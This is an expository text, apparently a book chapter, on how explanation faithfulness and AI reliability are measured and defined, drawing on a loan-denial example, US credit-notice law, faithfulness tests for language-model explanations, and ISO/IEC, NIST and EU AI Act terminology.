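Sufficiency in this sense is weaker than a sufficient reason, because it is checked against only one set of values for the missing facts, while a sufficient reason has to hold for every possible set. Suppose a variant of the loan model subtracted 0.2 for anyone with savings. An applicant with A and nothing else would still score 0.6 and be turned down, so {A} would look sufficient for denial. But an applicant with A and savings would score 0.4 and get the loan, so {A} would not be a sufficient reason.

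Attributions need a different measure, because they make numerical claims. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed infidelity, which checks how well the attributions predict changes in the score:

infidelity = average of (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here φ is the list of attributions and I is a change the tester makes to the input. The product φ · I is the drop in score that the attributions predict, and the part in square brackets is the actual drop. Lower values of the measure are better.

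The result depends on which changes the tester chooses. One set of attributions might give 0.3 to C and nothing to the debts, while another might give 0.3 to each of A, B and C, as the Shapley calculation did.

| Attributions for A, B and C | Infidelity, removing one fact at a time | Infidelity, removing all three together |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0.3 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.06 | 0 |

Either set of attributions can be perfect, depending on which facts the test removes. Removing A or B alone has no effect, as attributions of zero correctly predict. But removing all three facts together lowers the score by 0.9, which those attributions predict badly. So two auditors can both report "infidelity" and still disagree about which explanation is better.

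Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that several popular attribution methods each have the lowest possible infidelity for some choice of changes to the input. The gradient scores best when the changes are tiny and affect one feature at a time, and the Shapley value scores best when groups of features are removed with certain probabilities. This result unifies the methods, as they intended, but it also means that a vendor could choose a test on which its own product is bound to score best. An infidelity score is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester says what changes they made and why those changes matter to the people using the explanation.

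### Eight tests in one form

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, set out to describe such choices systematically. Their "faithfulness functional" has three components:

- the comparisons, which are the changed inputs and how often the tester uses each one;
- the assessment, which is what counts in the explanation's favour when the model responds to a change;
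- the aggregation, which is how the tester combines the assessments into one number.

They rewrote eight existing criteria in this form and showed that each new version ranks explanations exactly as the original does.

| Criterion | What the tester does | What counts in favour of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Makes a chosen set of changes | The attributions predict each change in the score |
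| Faithfulness correlation | Replaces random groups of features | Groups with larger total attributions cause larger drops |
| Comprehensiveness | Removes the rationale | The score falls |
| Area over the perturbation curve | Disturbs features in order of importance | The score falls quickly |
| Prediction gap on important features | Disturbs the top-ranked features | The score changes a lot in either direction |
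| Sufficiency | Keeps only the rationale | The score stays high |
| Insertion | Restores features to a blurred image in order of importance | The score recovers quickly |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features | Disturbs everything except the top-ranked features | The score hardly changes |

All of them take an average except faithfulness correlation, which calculates a correlation.

Small differences in the last column can matter. In the variant model with savings, suppose our applicant also has savings and so scores 0.7. Removing the savings raises the score to 0.9. A rationale that names savings would then get a comprehensiveness score of −0.2, because savings counted against denial. A measure of the absolute change would give the same rationale 0.2, because the model used savings. Which measure is right depends on whether the applicant asked "why was I denied?" or "what did you take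 into account?"

An earlier survey, *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), sorts the same kind of measures by the mistakes they detect. Some tests of attributions detect false negatives (important features that the explanation missed), some detect false positives (unimportant features that it included) and some detect both. The survey has a separate category for explanations that can make predictions themselves, such as a small decision tree. For these, the tester can compare the explanation's predictions with the model's.

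This sorting is easier to apply than the functional and more informative about what users need. A scientist looking for possible protein interactions can rule out false positives but may never discover what was missed in a false negative. A loan applicant who acts on a false positive wastes time and money. In Subhash and colleagues' example, the applicant needs a list of features that really would change the outcome.

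But it assumes that we already know which features are important. For our applicant, A is a false positive if "important" means that clearing A would change the decision, but not if it means that A was enough for the denial. Shanklin and colleagues ask testers to decide which meaning they are using before they count mistakes.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Two auditors might disagree about whether "because of A" is faithful for any of three reasons. They might have different concepts of faithfulness, for instance if one cares about the model's internal computation and the other only about how its output responds to changes. They might share an incomplete concept but fill its gaps differently. Or they might agree on exactly what to measure, but one of them has measured it badly.

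Shanklin and colleagues argue that the eight criteria disagree because explanations are incompletely specified. An explanation can be accurate only if it amounts to a definite claim, and neither attributions nor rationales do by themselves. The rationale {A} could mean that A was enough to produce the score or that the score depended on A. A general requirement that explanations be faithful doesn't settle which is meant, so someone has to decide.

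The loan example supports their view that the conflict is not only measurement error, because we can calculate every number exactly and the rankings still conflict. Shanklin and colleagues prove the same point using a model with four features and three sets of attributions, each of which ranks first on a different measure (infidelity, sufficiency or comprehensiveness). They built the example to produce a conflict, so it shows that the measures can conflict but not how often they do.

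With real models, measurement error can add to the disagreement. Deleting words from a sentence often leaves a fragment unlike anything the model saw in training, so the score may fall because the text is strange, not because the deleted words mattered. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the choice of replacement for a removed feature may be a matter of specification in one setting and a matter of error in another. Checks of a metric's consistency, like those Tomsett's group borrowed from psychology, can expose some errors but can't show that the tester chose the right thing to measure.

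Their case against rival concepts is less convincing. A test fits the functional only if it uses nothing from the model except its scores for the original and changed inputs. Every test that qualifies therefore judges the model by its outputs, so the eight unsurprisingly share that standard. They also leave out tests that change the model itself, such as one that removes features and then retrains it.

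The program that reads both debts and the program that stops at A produce the same scores, so all eight criteria give the same results for both. An auditor who wants to know what the program did for this applicant will still say that "because of A" better fits the program that stops at A. The auditor is using a rival concept, arguably closer to Jacovi and Goldberg's "reasoning process". Shanklin and colleagues mention this possible rival and limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales. Within those limits their explanation is the best available, but it doesn't settle the wider argument about whether outputs are enough.

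Before choosing any of the three components, we also have to choose which score to explain. The conflict between {A} and {C} arose because we explained the risk score of 0.9. Suppose we explain the decision instead, with s = 1 for denial and s = 0 for approval. Then {A} has a sufficiency of 0 and {C} has a sufficiency of 1, while both have a comprehensiveness of 0, so {A} is at least as good on both measures. {A, B} is perfect on both, because keeping the debts ensures a denial and removing them prevents it. Some apparent disagreements about faithfulness may disappear once people agree on which output they want explained.

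### Denial notices under US credit law

If the requirement is incomplete, the rest has to come from the setting in which it is applied. Shanklin and colleagues test this on the notices that US lenders send when they refuse credit. The 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, implemented by Regulation B, require these notices, which must state the "principal reasons" for the decision.

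Shanklin and colleagues report that, under the official interpretation of the rule, the stated reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may cite only factors it scored, and may not leave out one that was a principal reason. So a notice that cited the application channel, D, would fail, however plausible it sounded. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that lenders using complex algorithms must still give accurate reasons. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the statute and the official interpretation still apply.

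The rule doesn't prescribe one way to select the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues examine a method by Nair and others at the bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for it. The method groups related features into factors and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It then uses a Shapley calculation to divide the difference in score among the factors, and the notice names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this is equivalent to ranking possible notices of the same length by a version of faithfulness correlation, so anyone who uses the method is also adopting that measure of faithfulness.

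One choice is which reference profile to use. Shanklin and colleagues favour an applicant who only just qualified, because the notice has to explain the denial and should show where the denied applicant fell short. Nair's method allows such a profile, but its published example uses a more favourable one, at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

In the loan model, the choice of reference applicant affects which reasons a notice gives. If the reference applicant has none of the four facts, A, B and C each get 0.3, and a notice limited to two reasons could list any pair. Suppose instead that the reference is an approved applicant whose only adverse fact is a missed payment, with a score of 0.3, the highest that still gets a loan. Both people missed a payment, so C gets 0, while A and B get 0.3 each. The notice would then list the two debts, which kept our applicant from being approved.

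The law supports this choice but doesn't require it. The official interpretation gives two examples of acceptable methods. One compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average among people at or slightly above the passing score, as Shanklin and colleagues prefer. The other uses the average among all applicants. A lender could use the second method and give different reasons, so the argument for a reference near the threshold rests mainly on the purpose of the notice.

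Factors that act together are harder to deal with. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley calculation assigns 2 each to short history and heavy credit use, so a notice that gives two reasons will list late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the first two factors would lower the log-odds by the full 4. If the figure for credit use was a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

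That suggests naming the factors that would help most if each were corrected alone. For our applicant, this rule would pick the missed payment, as the programs that removed one fact at a time did, but clearing it would not change the decision. Shanklin and colleagues recognize this problem but don't propose a replacement for the Shapley ranking.

So the law requires the reasons to be true of the model, but it doesn't specify how to rank factors that act together. Shanklin and colleagues also leave the choice of assessment and aggregation for future work. A lender who uses the Shapley ranking still has to argue that a "principal reason" is one with a large share of the score difference. The lender doesn't have to explain how the factors combine, though for an applicant like ours that explanation is the most useful thing a notice could include.

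### Explanations that language models write

A language model can explain its answer in ordinary sentences, either afterwards or beforehand in a chain of thought. These explanations look more informative than a list of features, but they are harder to test because someone has to decide what they mean.

In most tests, a tester changes something and checks whether the model's outputs are still consistent with each other. Suppose the bank asks a language model to assess applications. A tester adds the sentence "The applicant applied by phone" to one, and the answer changes from approval to denial. If the explanation mentions only debts, it fails the test. In another test, the tester inserts a mistake into the chain of thought. If the final answer stays the same, the tester concludes that the model wasn't relying on its written reasoning.

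Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that such tests measure self-consistency, which is whether a model's outputs agree with each other. They regard self-consistency as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model could produce its answers by one internal process and its explanations by another. If the answers and explanations still agreed, comparing them would not reveal that they came from different processes.

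To see whether the tests at least agree, they ran seven existing ones and a measure of their own on 11 language models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. The results varied widely. When one version of LLaMA 2 had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the share of its explanations rated faithful ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. Some of that spread comes from comparing different kinds of explanation, but the range was still 1% to 58% among tests of the model's chains of thought alone.

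GPT-2, the weakest of the models, is an example of how this can happen. On the same task, it scored 100% on two tests and 0% on three others. Its answers hardly change when the text does, so it passes any test that requires the answer to stay the same (such as when the tester hints at a wrong answer) and fails any test that requires the answer to change (such as when the tester adds a mistake to the reasoning). None of these scores measures whether GPT-2's explanations are true.

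This is good evidence that the tests don't all measure one property, but some of them may still measure faithfulness. The older tests' results also vary a good deal from one run to the next. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems, but the argument about inner workings doesn't depend on those percentages.

How far that argument holds depends on what faithfulness means. If a faithful explanation must describe the model's internal process, Parcalabescu and Frank are right that agreement between outputs can't establish faithfulness. If it must instead reflect how the model responds to changes, as in the eight criteria that Shanklin and colleagues examined, some of these tests provide evidence. When adding a sentence about the phone changes the answer and the explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation has left out something that made a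 difference. The tester still needs some care, because the added sentence may have led the model to weigh another part of the application differently. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because the tester has tried only a few of the possible changes.

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, doesn't edit the input. It estimates how much each word of the input contributed to the answer and how much it contributed to the explanation, then calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists. A value of 1 means that the proportions are the same. Suppose the contributions of A, B and C to the answer are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and their contributions to the explanation are 0.5, 0 and 0.5. The similarity is

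(0.5 × 0.5) / (√0.5 × √0.5) = 0.5

The tester can now see that the answer drew on both debts, while the explanation drew on one debt and the missed payment. But CC-SHAP measures which words influenced the explanation, not what the explanation says. A model could draw on exactly the same words for both, write "your debts did not matter" as its explanation, and get a perfect score. Parcalabescu and Frank accept that CC-SHAP also measures self-consistency, though they think it comes closer to the model's inner workings.

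Parcalabescu and Frank reach a similar verdict on two 2024 studies that refined the earlier tests. Siegel and colleagues compare the model's probabilities before and after an edit, so nobody has to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. Matton and colleagues compare the influences cited in a model's explanation with those found by an interpretability method. Parcalabescu and Frank suggest that future work should look more at the model's internal mechanisms.

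Researchers can also test a faithfulness metric by making some explanations bad on purpose. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) does this for the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The program that writes the explanations normally receives both sentences and the model's answer. For the check, it receives only one of the three, and a good metric should then give its explanations a worse score. Full information doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation, so the check compares bad explanations with ones that are probably better. Failing the check is a reason to doubt a metric, but a metric that passes may still miss subtler faults.

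If the bank uses a language model, it can avoid most of these arguments by describing its test and the results: "We added an irrelevant fact to 500 applications. The answer changed in 40 cases, and the explanation mentioned the added fact in 26 of them." Reporting only "65% faithful" would leave out how often the answer changed and what the testers had added. It would also suggest that the testers had looked inside the model.

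## Checking standards and official glossaries

Before the bank chooses a word for its letters, it should check whether a law, contract or technical standard it has to follow already defines that word. Most standards are voluntary, so their definitions bind the bank only if a law or contract cites them, or if the bank claims to follow them.

Many of the relevant definitions come from documents that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write together. Three matter most here, and people usually refer to them by number. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), or 22989, defines general AI terms. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), or TS 5723, defines terms for trustworthiness in information technology. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning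 (ML) models* (2025), or TS 6254, covers ways of explaining AI systems.

### Finding the definition that applies

If a vendor says its software follows TS 6254 and the bank wants to know what "reliable" means in the vendor's documents, the bank should first check the definitions in TS 6254 itself. It should then check the normative references, which are other documents whose contents count, in whole or in part, as requirements. TS 6254 has only one, the 2022 edition of 22989.

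The year in a reference matters because, under the standard wording that ISO and IEC use, a dated reference means that edition alone, while an undated one means the latest edition and any amendments. TS 6254 cites 22989 with a date, so if the two bodies changed a definition in 22989 next year, the old one would still apply to anyone following the current TS 6254.

Amendments are easy to miss because they appear as separate documents. A draft first amendment to ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), adds terms for generative AI, such as "prompt" and "foundation model". Voting on it closed in November 2025, and a European catalogue gives March 2027 as the publication date. The draft leaves clause 3.5 unchanged, which holds the trustworthiness terms, including reliability. DIN, the German standards body, also lists a second amendment under *Artificial intelligence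 concepts and terminology*, as a project that began in October 2025. The British catalogue marks ISO/IEC TS 5723 as current but under review, and the American one shows no amendments or corrections to it. The 2022 definitions therefore still look current, but anyone who relies on them should check these projects again before signing anything.

An edition with a later date can have the same contents as an earlier one. The 2023 European edition of 22989 from CEN-CENELEC, which Britain also adopted, is identical to the 2022 text.

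### What the documents define

Two other documents often apply to AI systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The EU AI Act is a law whose strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including most that assess people's creditworthiness.

| Document | Reliability | Robustness | Explainability | Soundness or faithfulness |
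|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Consistent, intended behaviour and results | Keeping up performance under any circumstances | Expressing the important factors behind results in a way people can understand | Not defined |
| ISO/IEC TS 5723 | Two definitions: consistency, and working without failure for a given time | Keeping up performance under a variety of circumstances | No entry among its 21 characteristics | No entry among its 21 characteristics |
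| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Refers readers to 22989 | Refers readers to 22989 | Enabling a given audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour | No heading for either, though it has one for completeness |
| NIST framework | Working without failure for a given time | Same as TS 5723 | Representing the mechanisms behind the system's operation | Not defined |
| EU AI Act | Not defined | Required of high-risk systems but not defined | Not defined | Not defined |

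The bank will therefore find little official help with "sound" or "faithful", and will have to define either word itself. The 21 entries in TS 5723 also leave out confidence and assurance. A better source for assurance is ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, a standard on systems and software assurance, which defines it as grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved. "Confidence" in that definition means assurance confidence, not model confidence.

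Small changes of wording can change what a vendor has promised. TS 5723 takes its definition of robustness from 22989 but changes "any circumstances" to "a variety of circumstances". If the loan software fails only when a data feed breaks, that failure refutes a claim that it is robust under "any circumstances". The software could still be robust under "a variety of circumstances", but the vendor would have to say which circumstances it tested.

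TS 6254 makes a similar change to the definition of transparency. In 22989, a transparent system's relevant information is "made available" to the people concerned, and TS 6254 replaces "made available" with "communicated". A bank that puts the details on an obscure page of its website has made them available, but would struggle to argue that it had communicated them to an applicant.

The two definitions of explainability differ over the audience. A letter written for people in general could satisfy 22989, but TS 6254 requires the bank to name an audience, so the same letter might pass for loan officers and fail for applicants. Both definitions imply that the stated reasons must be the real ones, since a letter that wrongly cited the application channel would give neither the important factors nor the reasons for the system's behaviour. Neither definition includes a way for an auditor to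 check this. NIST separates explainability from interpretability, which it uses for the meaning of an output in its context, whereas TS 6254 uses "explainability" for both because usage in the field is inconsistent.

The AI Act, by contrast, sets duties without defining most of these words. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organizations that deploy them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. For the loan model, that organization is the bank, so information that satisfies Article 13 might still mean nothing to the applicant. Article 15 requires appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in those respects throughout the system's life. To show that it meets Article 15, a vendor has to address each of these properties, not just call its product reliable.

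### One agent, two verdicts

Suppose the bank buys an AI agent to send its denial letters. The vendor designed the agent to close any case that has no phone number and documented this in the manual. But the bank requires a letter for every denial. In a month with 1,000 denials, 40 applicants have no phone number, and the agent fails the same way each time, closing the case without sending a letter.

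The vendor can call the agent reliable under the consistency definition in ISO/IEC 22989, because it did what its designers intended every time. The agent is unreliable under the failure-free definition, which ISO/IEC TS 5723 gives for systems, because it had to perform as required for the whole month and failed 40 times.

The verdicts conflict because "intended" suggests the designer's plan, while "required" suggests the customer's needs. The bank could dispute the vendor's verdict, since the consistency definition doesn't specify whose intention counts. If the agent had closed the cases because of a bug, it would be unreliable under both definitions, since nobody intended that behaviour. People who quote the consistency definition from memory tend to drop "intended", and then a system that fails the same way every time counts as reliable. That looser meaning is close to what Rabanser and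 colleagues measure as outcome consistency.

Conversely, an agent might send every letter correctly and on time, but word the letters differently and take different steps on each run. It would have no failures, but someone applying the consistency definition could reasonably object to it.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Outline for Form 4*, a proposal for a new standard on assessing AI reliability, includes both meanings. It uses the definition of "reliability" from 22989 and adds "reliability level", a measure of failure-free operation for a specified time under stated conditions. The same report could then accurately describe the bank's agent as "reliable" and as having a poor "reliability level", which is likely to confuse anyone who hasn't read the definitions. StandICT.eu's *Reliability assessment of AI systems*, a catalogue entry with a matching description, lists the document as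 a working draft, so the wording may still change.

### Why one word gets several definitions

TS 5723 takes most of its definitions from existing ISO and IEC vocabularies. It uses those that best suit trustworthiness, and sometimes keeps more than one because different fields need different meanings. Integrity, quality, reliability, resilience and transparency each have two definitions. A tag in angle brackets before each definition gives its field. For reliability, the consistency definition is tagged "cybersecurity" and the failure-free definition is tagged "system".

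These tags help less than they seem to. Electropedia's *reliability* (2020), an entry in the IEC's free online dictionary, has the same consistency definition but is tagged "Internet of Things". Both entries cite the same vocabulary for information security. The failure-free definition comes from the IEC's own vocabulary, which Electropedia also publishes, so the dictionary contains both meanings. A loan system that runs on a network is both a system and a cybersecurity concern, so the tags can't show which definition its vendor meant.

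TS 6254 handles "black box" better by giving each of the phrase's two meanings its own name. In a closed box, users can obtain only the outputs. An opaque box has no built-in interpretability. If a vendor kept our loan rule secret and returned only the scores, the model would be closed but not opaque, because anybody who saw the rule could follow it. A large neural network whose internal numbers are public is opaque but not closed. Using separate names avoids the ambiguity altogether, whereas a tag works only if the writer remembers to include it.

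NIST's glossary, *The Language of Trustworthy AI*, also collects definitions of the same term from different sources. Reading it can show you that a colleague may mean something else by a term, but it can't tell you which meaning they intended or make two contracts consistent. Neither this glossary nor the joint list of AI terms that the EU and the US first published in 2023 overrides a definition in a law or a contract.

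When documents differ, the bank should follow any definition in the law first, then the one in its contract, then the one in the standard it claims to follow. If a law and a contract both apply but define a word differently, the bank has to meet both requirements and should report on them separately. It helps to print the definition beside the claim, with the document's number and year: "Reliable here has the system meaning in ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022. The agent sent every required letter between 1 and 30 September." Readers who prefer another definition can then see that the claim doesn't address it.

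### Where reliability sits among the other words

Documents can also differ in which properties they put under which heading. Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), mostly from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, wrote *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a catalogue for developers and auditors assessing AI applications. It divides trustworthiness into six dimensions: fairness; autonomy and control; transparency; reliability; safety and security; and data protection.

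Their reliability dimension covers five areas of risk. One is standard cases, where the main concern is whether outputs are correct. The others are robustness, catching the model's errors, estimating uncertainty, and keeping all of this under control as the system changes. The auditor analyses the risks in each area, sets criteria, reviews the measures taken and reaches an overall assessment, then writes a summary for the whole dimension.

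The bank's model might predict defaults well for ordinary applicants but estimate its own uncertainty poorly, and readers would not learn this if the bank quoted only the summary, "reliability: acceptable". Whether an explanation is true would fit more naturally under transparency, where the catalogue has separate areas for users and affected people, for experts, and for auditability. A vendor that wrote "our explanations are reliable" could therefore send an auditor to the wrong chapter.

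TS 25058, a guide to evaluating the quality of AI systems (ISO/IEC, 2024), likewise places robustness under reliability, together with maturity, availability, fault tolerance and recoverability. But TS 5723 lists robustness and reliability side by side, so "reliable but not robust" makes sense under TS 5723 and is close to a contradiction under the other two. The name for the broader concept also varies. *Reliability*, an entry in an online handbook on trustworthy AI, gives "dependability" as a synonym for reliability, although engineers use "dependability" for the broader concept.

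Trustworthiness is broader than reliability in all these schemes. TS 5723 defines it as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way, and lists reliability as one of 15 characteristics. TS 6254 uses almost the same definition but lists only 12, leaving out accuracy, controllability and robustness. Both lists are only examples, and neither includes explainability, but NIST's list does. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) summarizes NIST's characteristics as including validity, reliability, safety, security, accountability, transparency and fairness. A vendor that has demonstrated reliability has therefore demonstrated only part of trustworthiness, whichever list the bank follows. Because trustworthiness must also be verifiable, a loan officer's trust in the system is not enough to establish it.

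Lawyers may mean something else. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, argue that the AI Act's requirements amount to a standard of "correct functioning", which substitutes for trustworthiness. A system counts as trustworthy in a given setting if it keeps meeting requirements fixed in advance. This is their interpretation, not a definition in the Act. They acknowledge that an update can stay within the requirements and still change how people ought to rely on the system's outputs. The bank might retrain its model and remain compliant, but officers who had learned when to trust the old version would have to learn again.

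### When a language has one word for two ideas

Translation can remove a distinction in the English text. The French title of ISO/IEC's *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020) translates "trustworthiness" as *fiabilité*, which is also the usual French word for reliability. An auditor who works from the French can't tell from that word alone whether a vendor is claiming trustworthiness or only reliability, which is one part of it.

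Chinese has a similar problem with safety and security, since technical writers translate both as *anquan*. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao*, a word that suggests guarding and protection, for security. Zhao takes from Bloomfield and Rushby a simple distinction in which safety is about the system harming its environment and security is about the environment harming the system. The British government evidently saw a difference when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

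Zhao's main example is an assurance case for the claim that a self-driving car has a safeguard for every hazard its engineers have identified. An attacker could defeat that claim by bypassing the check on software updates and installing an update that changes how the car perceives objects. If the reviewers' documents call both hazards and attacks *anquan* problems, the reviewers might ask whether the list of hazards is complete but never ask for evidence about attackers. They would then miss the weakness in the update check, even though nobody had made a false statement.

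The example is plausible, but Zhao doesn't test whether reviewers make this mistake or whether the new word would prevent it. Zhao accepts that experienced engineers can often tell from context which meaning is intended. Zhao also acknowledges the strongest objection, which is that *anquan* is already in the titles of laws, standards and textbooks, and therefore suggests leaving official names unchanged and adding the new word in a note where the name first appears. If the new word doesn't reduce misunderstandings, Zhao expects it to fall out of use.

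The same approach works in English. If a contract uses "reliability" to mean consistency, the bank can keep the word and add "meaning that the agent behaves as designed; we report failures separately".

"AI assurance" is harder to translate because Chinese has no settled term for it. Zhao knows of no accepted translation in China's national standard for AI terminology and provisionally uses *AI baozhang*, keeping the English beside it where necessary. Zhao uses the term for activities such as testing, auditing and arguing that a system can be trusted, whereas in ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1 "assurance" means the grounds for confidence that such work produces. A translator of the bank's assurance case would need to know which meaning the bank intended, so the bank should define "assurance" in the English text before sending it out.

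## Choosing a term and defending the choice

If no law, contract or standard prescribes a term, the bank has to choose its own word for what is good about its denial letters. It could call them reliable, faithful, correct or sound, but someone at the bank would object to each. Researchers face the same problem, and some have published their reasons for choosing one word over another. These suggest six criteria.

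| Criterion | What the bank should ask |
|---|---|
| Fit | Does the word describe the letter, or really the software or the decision? |
| Established use | What do our readers already mean by it? |
| False suggestions | What will readers assume that we haven't shown? |
| Test | Can we check the claim, and could a bad letter fail the check? |
| Degrees | Can a letter have some of this property, or only all or none? |
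| Clashes | Do we use the same word for something else in this document? |

### Keeping a contested word

Rabanser and colleagues chose "reliability" as the name for the consistency, robustness, predictability and safety of AI agents. They say safety standards use the word for the kind of behaviour they study. They admit that their framework overlaps substantially with "dependability", but they rejected that term because it draws attention to availability and maintainability, which depend more on the servers that run an agent than on how the agent behaves. They avoided "trustworthiness" because AI researchers also use it for fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy, which Rabanser and colleagues didn't measure.

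Both rejected words would have implied too much, but so does "reliability" to engineers, who reserve it for a probability of failure-free operation. The group's overall score is not such a probability. An agent that can do only one task in a hundred could get a perfect score for overall reliability if it always did that task in the same way and with the same resources, even when tools failed, and reported full confidence on that task and none on the others. An engineer who read the score as a chance of success would greatly overestimate how often the agent succeeds.

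Rabanser and colleagues reply that they are offering a working measure, not a new definition. They also argue that research on agents could develop in the same order as software engineering, where engineers began by counting defects and estimating failure rates, and only later developed formal models of how reliability grows during testing.

This defends the measurements well but the name less well, since the group could have made the same measurements under another name. The appeal to safety standards also helps less than it seems to, because one major standard, as the group points out, ties its safety levels to target probabilities of dangerous failure, which the group's scores lack. In the engineers' scheme, safety is also separate from reliability. The group puts safety under reliability but leaves it out of the overall reliability score, so "reliability" covers four dimensions in the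 group's classification and three in its score.

"Reliable" is also a word of praise, so readers will assume that more reliability is better. Rabanser and colleagues accept that this isn't always so, and they advise people to reweight or leave out any dimension that conflicts with their purpose. For example, a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be useless.

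In response to reviewers' comments, the group considered a title that emphasized measurement more than definition. They kept the old one because other researchers already knew and cited the paper by it, and a new title would have caused confusion. That reason is sensible but unrelated to whether the word fits. The bank should settle its wording before the first letters go out, because changing it will get harder afterward.

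On balance, "reliability" is defensible here, mainly because the paper defines the word, states which parts of the engineering definition are missing, and explains why it rejected the alternatives. However, readers who see only the score won't see these explanations.

### When a name suggests too much

Nauta and colleagues use "correctness" for how faithful an explanation is to the model. If the bank printed "We have checked the correctness of this explanation" at the bottom of a denial letter, many applicants would take it to mean that the bank was right to turn them down. Nauta and colleagues guard against this misreading by stating that correctness in their sense has nothing to do with the accuracy of the model's predictions. But they also write that the correctness of an explanation is independent of the correctness of the prediction, so they use the word for both. Their sentence is clear,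 but a hurried summary of it might not make clear which kind of correctness is meant.

"Correct" is also an awkward word for a property that comes in degrees, as all of their properties do. People usually think of a statement as correct or incorrect, so "80% correct" makes them ask which part is wrong. "Faithful" allows for degrees more easily, since a faithful translation can still lose something.

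All twelve of their properties have names that begin with "Co", including "coherence" for what others call plausibility. The shared prefix presumably influenced the choice of "coherence", which is defensible because people are more likely to use a checklist they can remember.

The strongest argument for Nauta and colleagues' term, correctness, is that it comes with tests, of which they list six kinds. In one, the tester applies the explanation method to a model whose workings are visible and compares the explanation with those workings, as an auditor can do with the loan rule. In another, the tester scrambles the model's internal numbers. If the explanation stays the same, it can't have depended on what the model learned, but a change doesn't prove that the explanation is correct.

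They use "fidelity" differently, to mean how often an explanation gives the same output as the model on the same cases. Suppose that all the bank's past applicants with debts, and no others, had applied by phone. The rule "deny anyone who applied by phone" would match every past decision and have perfect fidelity, but it would misdescribe the model, which ignores how people apply. A writer who treated "fidelity" and "correctness" as synonyms would wrongly call this rule correct.

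### Separate words for separate things

Some confusion comes from using "explanation" both for the software's activity and for the text it produces. The VXAI project at DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, avoids this with three words, which DFKI's *Terminology & Notation* sets out:

- The *explanandum* is what someone wants explained, such as the model and its denial of this applicant.
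- The *explanation* is the process of explaining, carried out by the algorithm.
- The *explanans* is the output, such as "A and C".

DFKI also uses "interpretation" for the process by which a person draws meaning from the output.

These words fit their objects well, and two of them are useful in a technical paper because they are so rare in ordinary speech that readers are unlikely to assume they know them. A loan officer, though, would need a glossary to read a sentence about the explanans. The remaining word is riskier because it looks familiar. For DFKI, "the explanation is reliable" would be a claim about the software. Nauta and colleagues define an explanation as a presentation of the model's reasoning or behaviour, so for them it would be a claim about the output. Both documents are careful, but the sentence would change meaning if copied from one to the other.

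A bank can get the same benefit in plain English by writing "the decision", "the explanation software" and "the letter". DFKI itself sometimes uses a broader term, "VXAI", for the method and its result together, arguing that most evaluation metrics assess them jointly.

Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022) argue in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* that a text can meet a technical definition of "explanation" and still be no use to the person who asked for it. Their example is a self-driving car that hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian. One account is unlikely to satisfy everyone involved, because a developer wants to know how the car processed its inputs, the passenger wants to know that it was avoiding a person, and a court wants to know who is responsible for the damage.

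They therefore ask developers to specify what the explanation is for, who will read it and what the system can report about its own workings. In the loan example, a programmer might need to see how the software read the applicant's data, while the applicant needs to know that clearing one debt won't be enough. Neither text could replace the other, and calling both "good explanations" would hide that.

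Gilpin and colleagues also warn against letting readers decide whether something counts as an explanation. They cite a 1978 study by Ellen Langer, which found that people may accept an empty reason if it has the form of a real one. In her best-known experiment, people at a photocopier let a stranger go ahead of them when the stranger gave the reason "because I have to make copies". A survey showing that applicants found the letters explanatory would therefore be weak evidence that the letters explained anything.

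Their own vocabulary shows how hard the problem is. They describe a saliency map that highlights the hospital's name on a cancer scan as accurate, because the model did use the name. But they also say that such maps aren't faithful, because the maps only approximate the model. They equate faithfulness with completeness, which Nauta and colleagues treat as a separate property from correctness, so the two statements are compatible.

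### Names for a model's written reasoning

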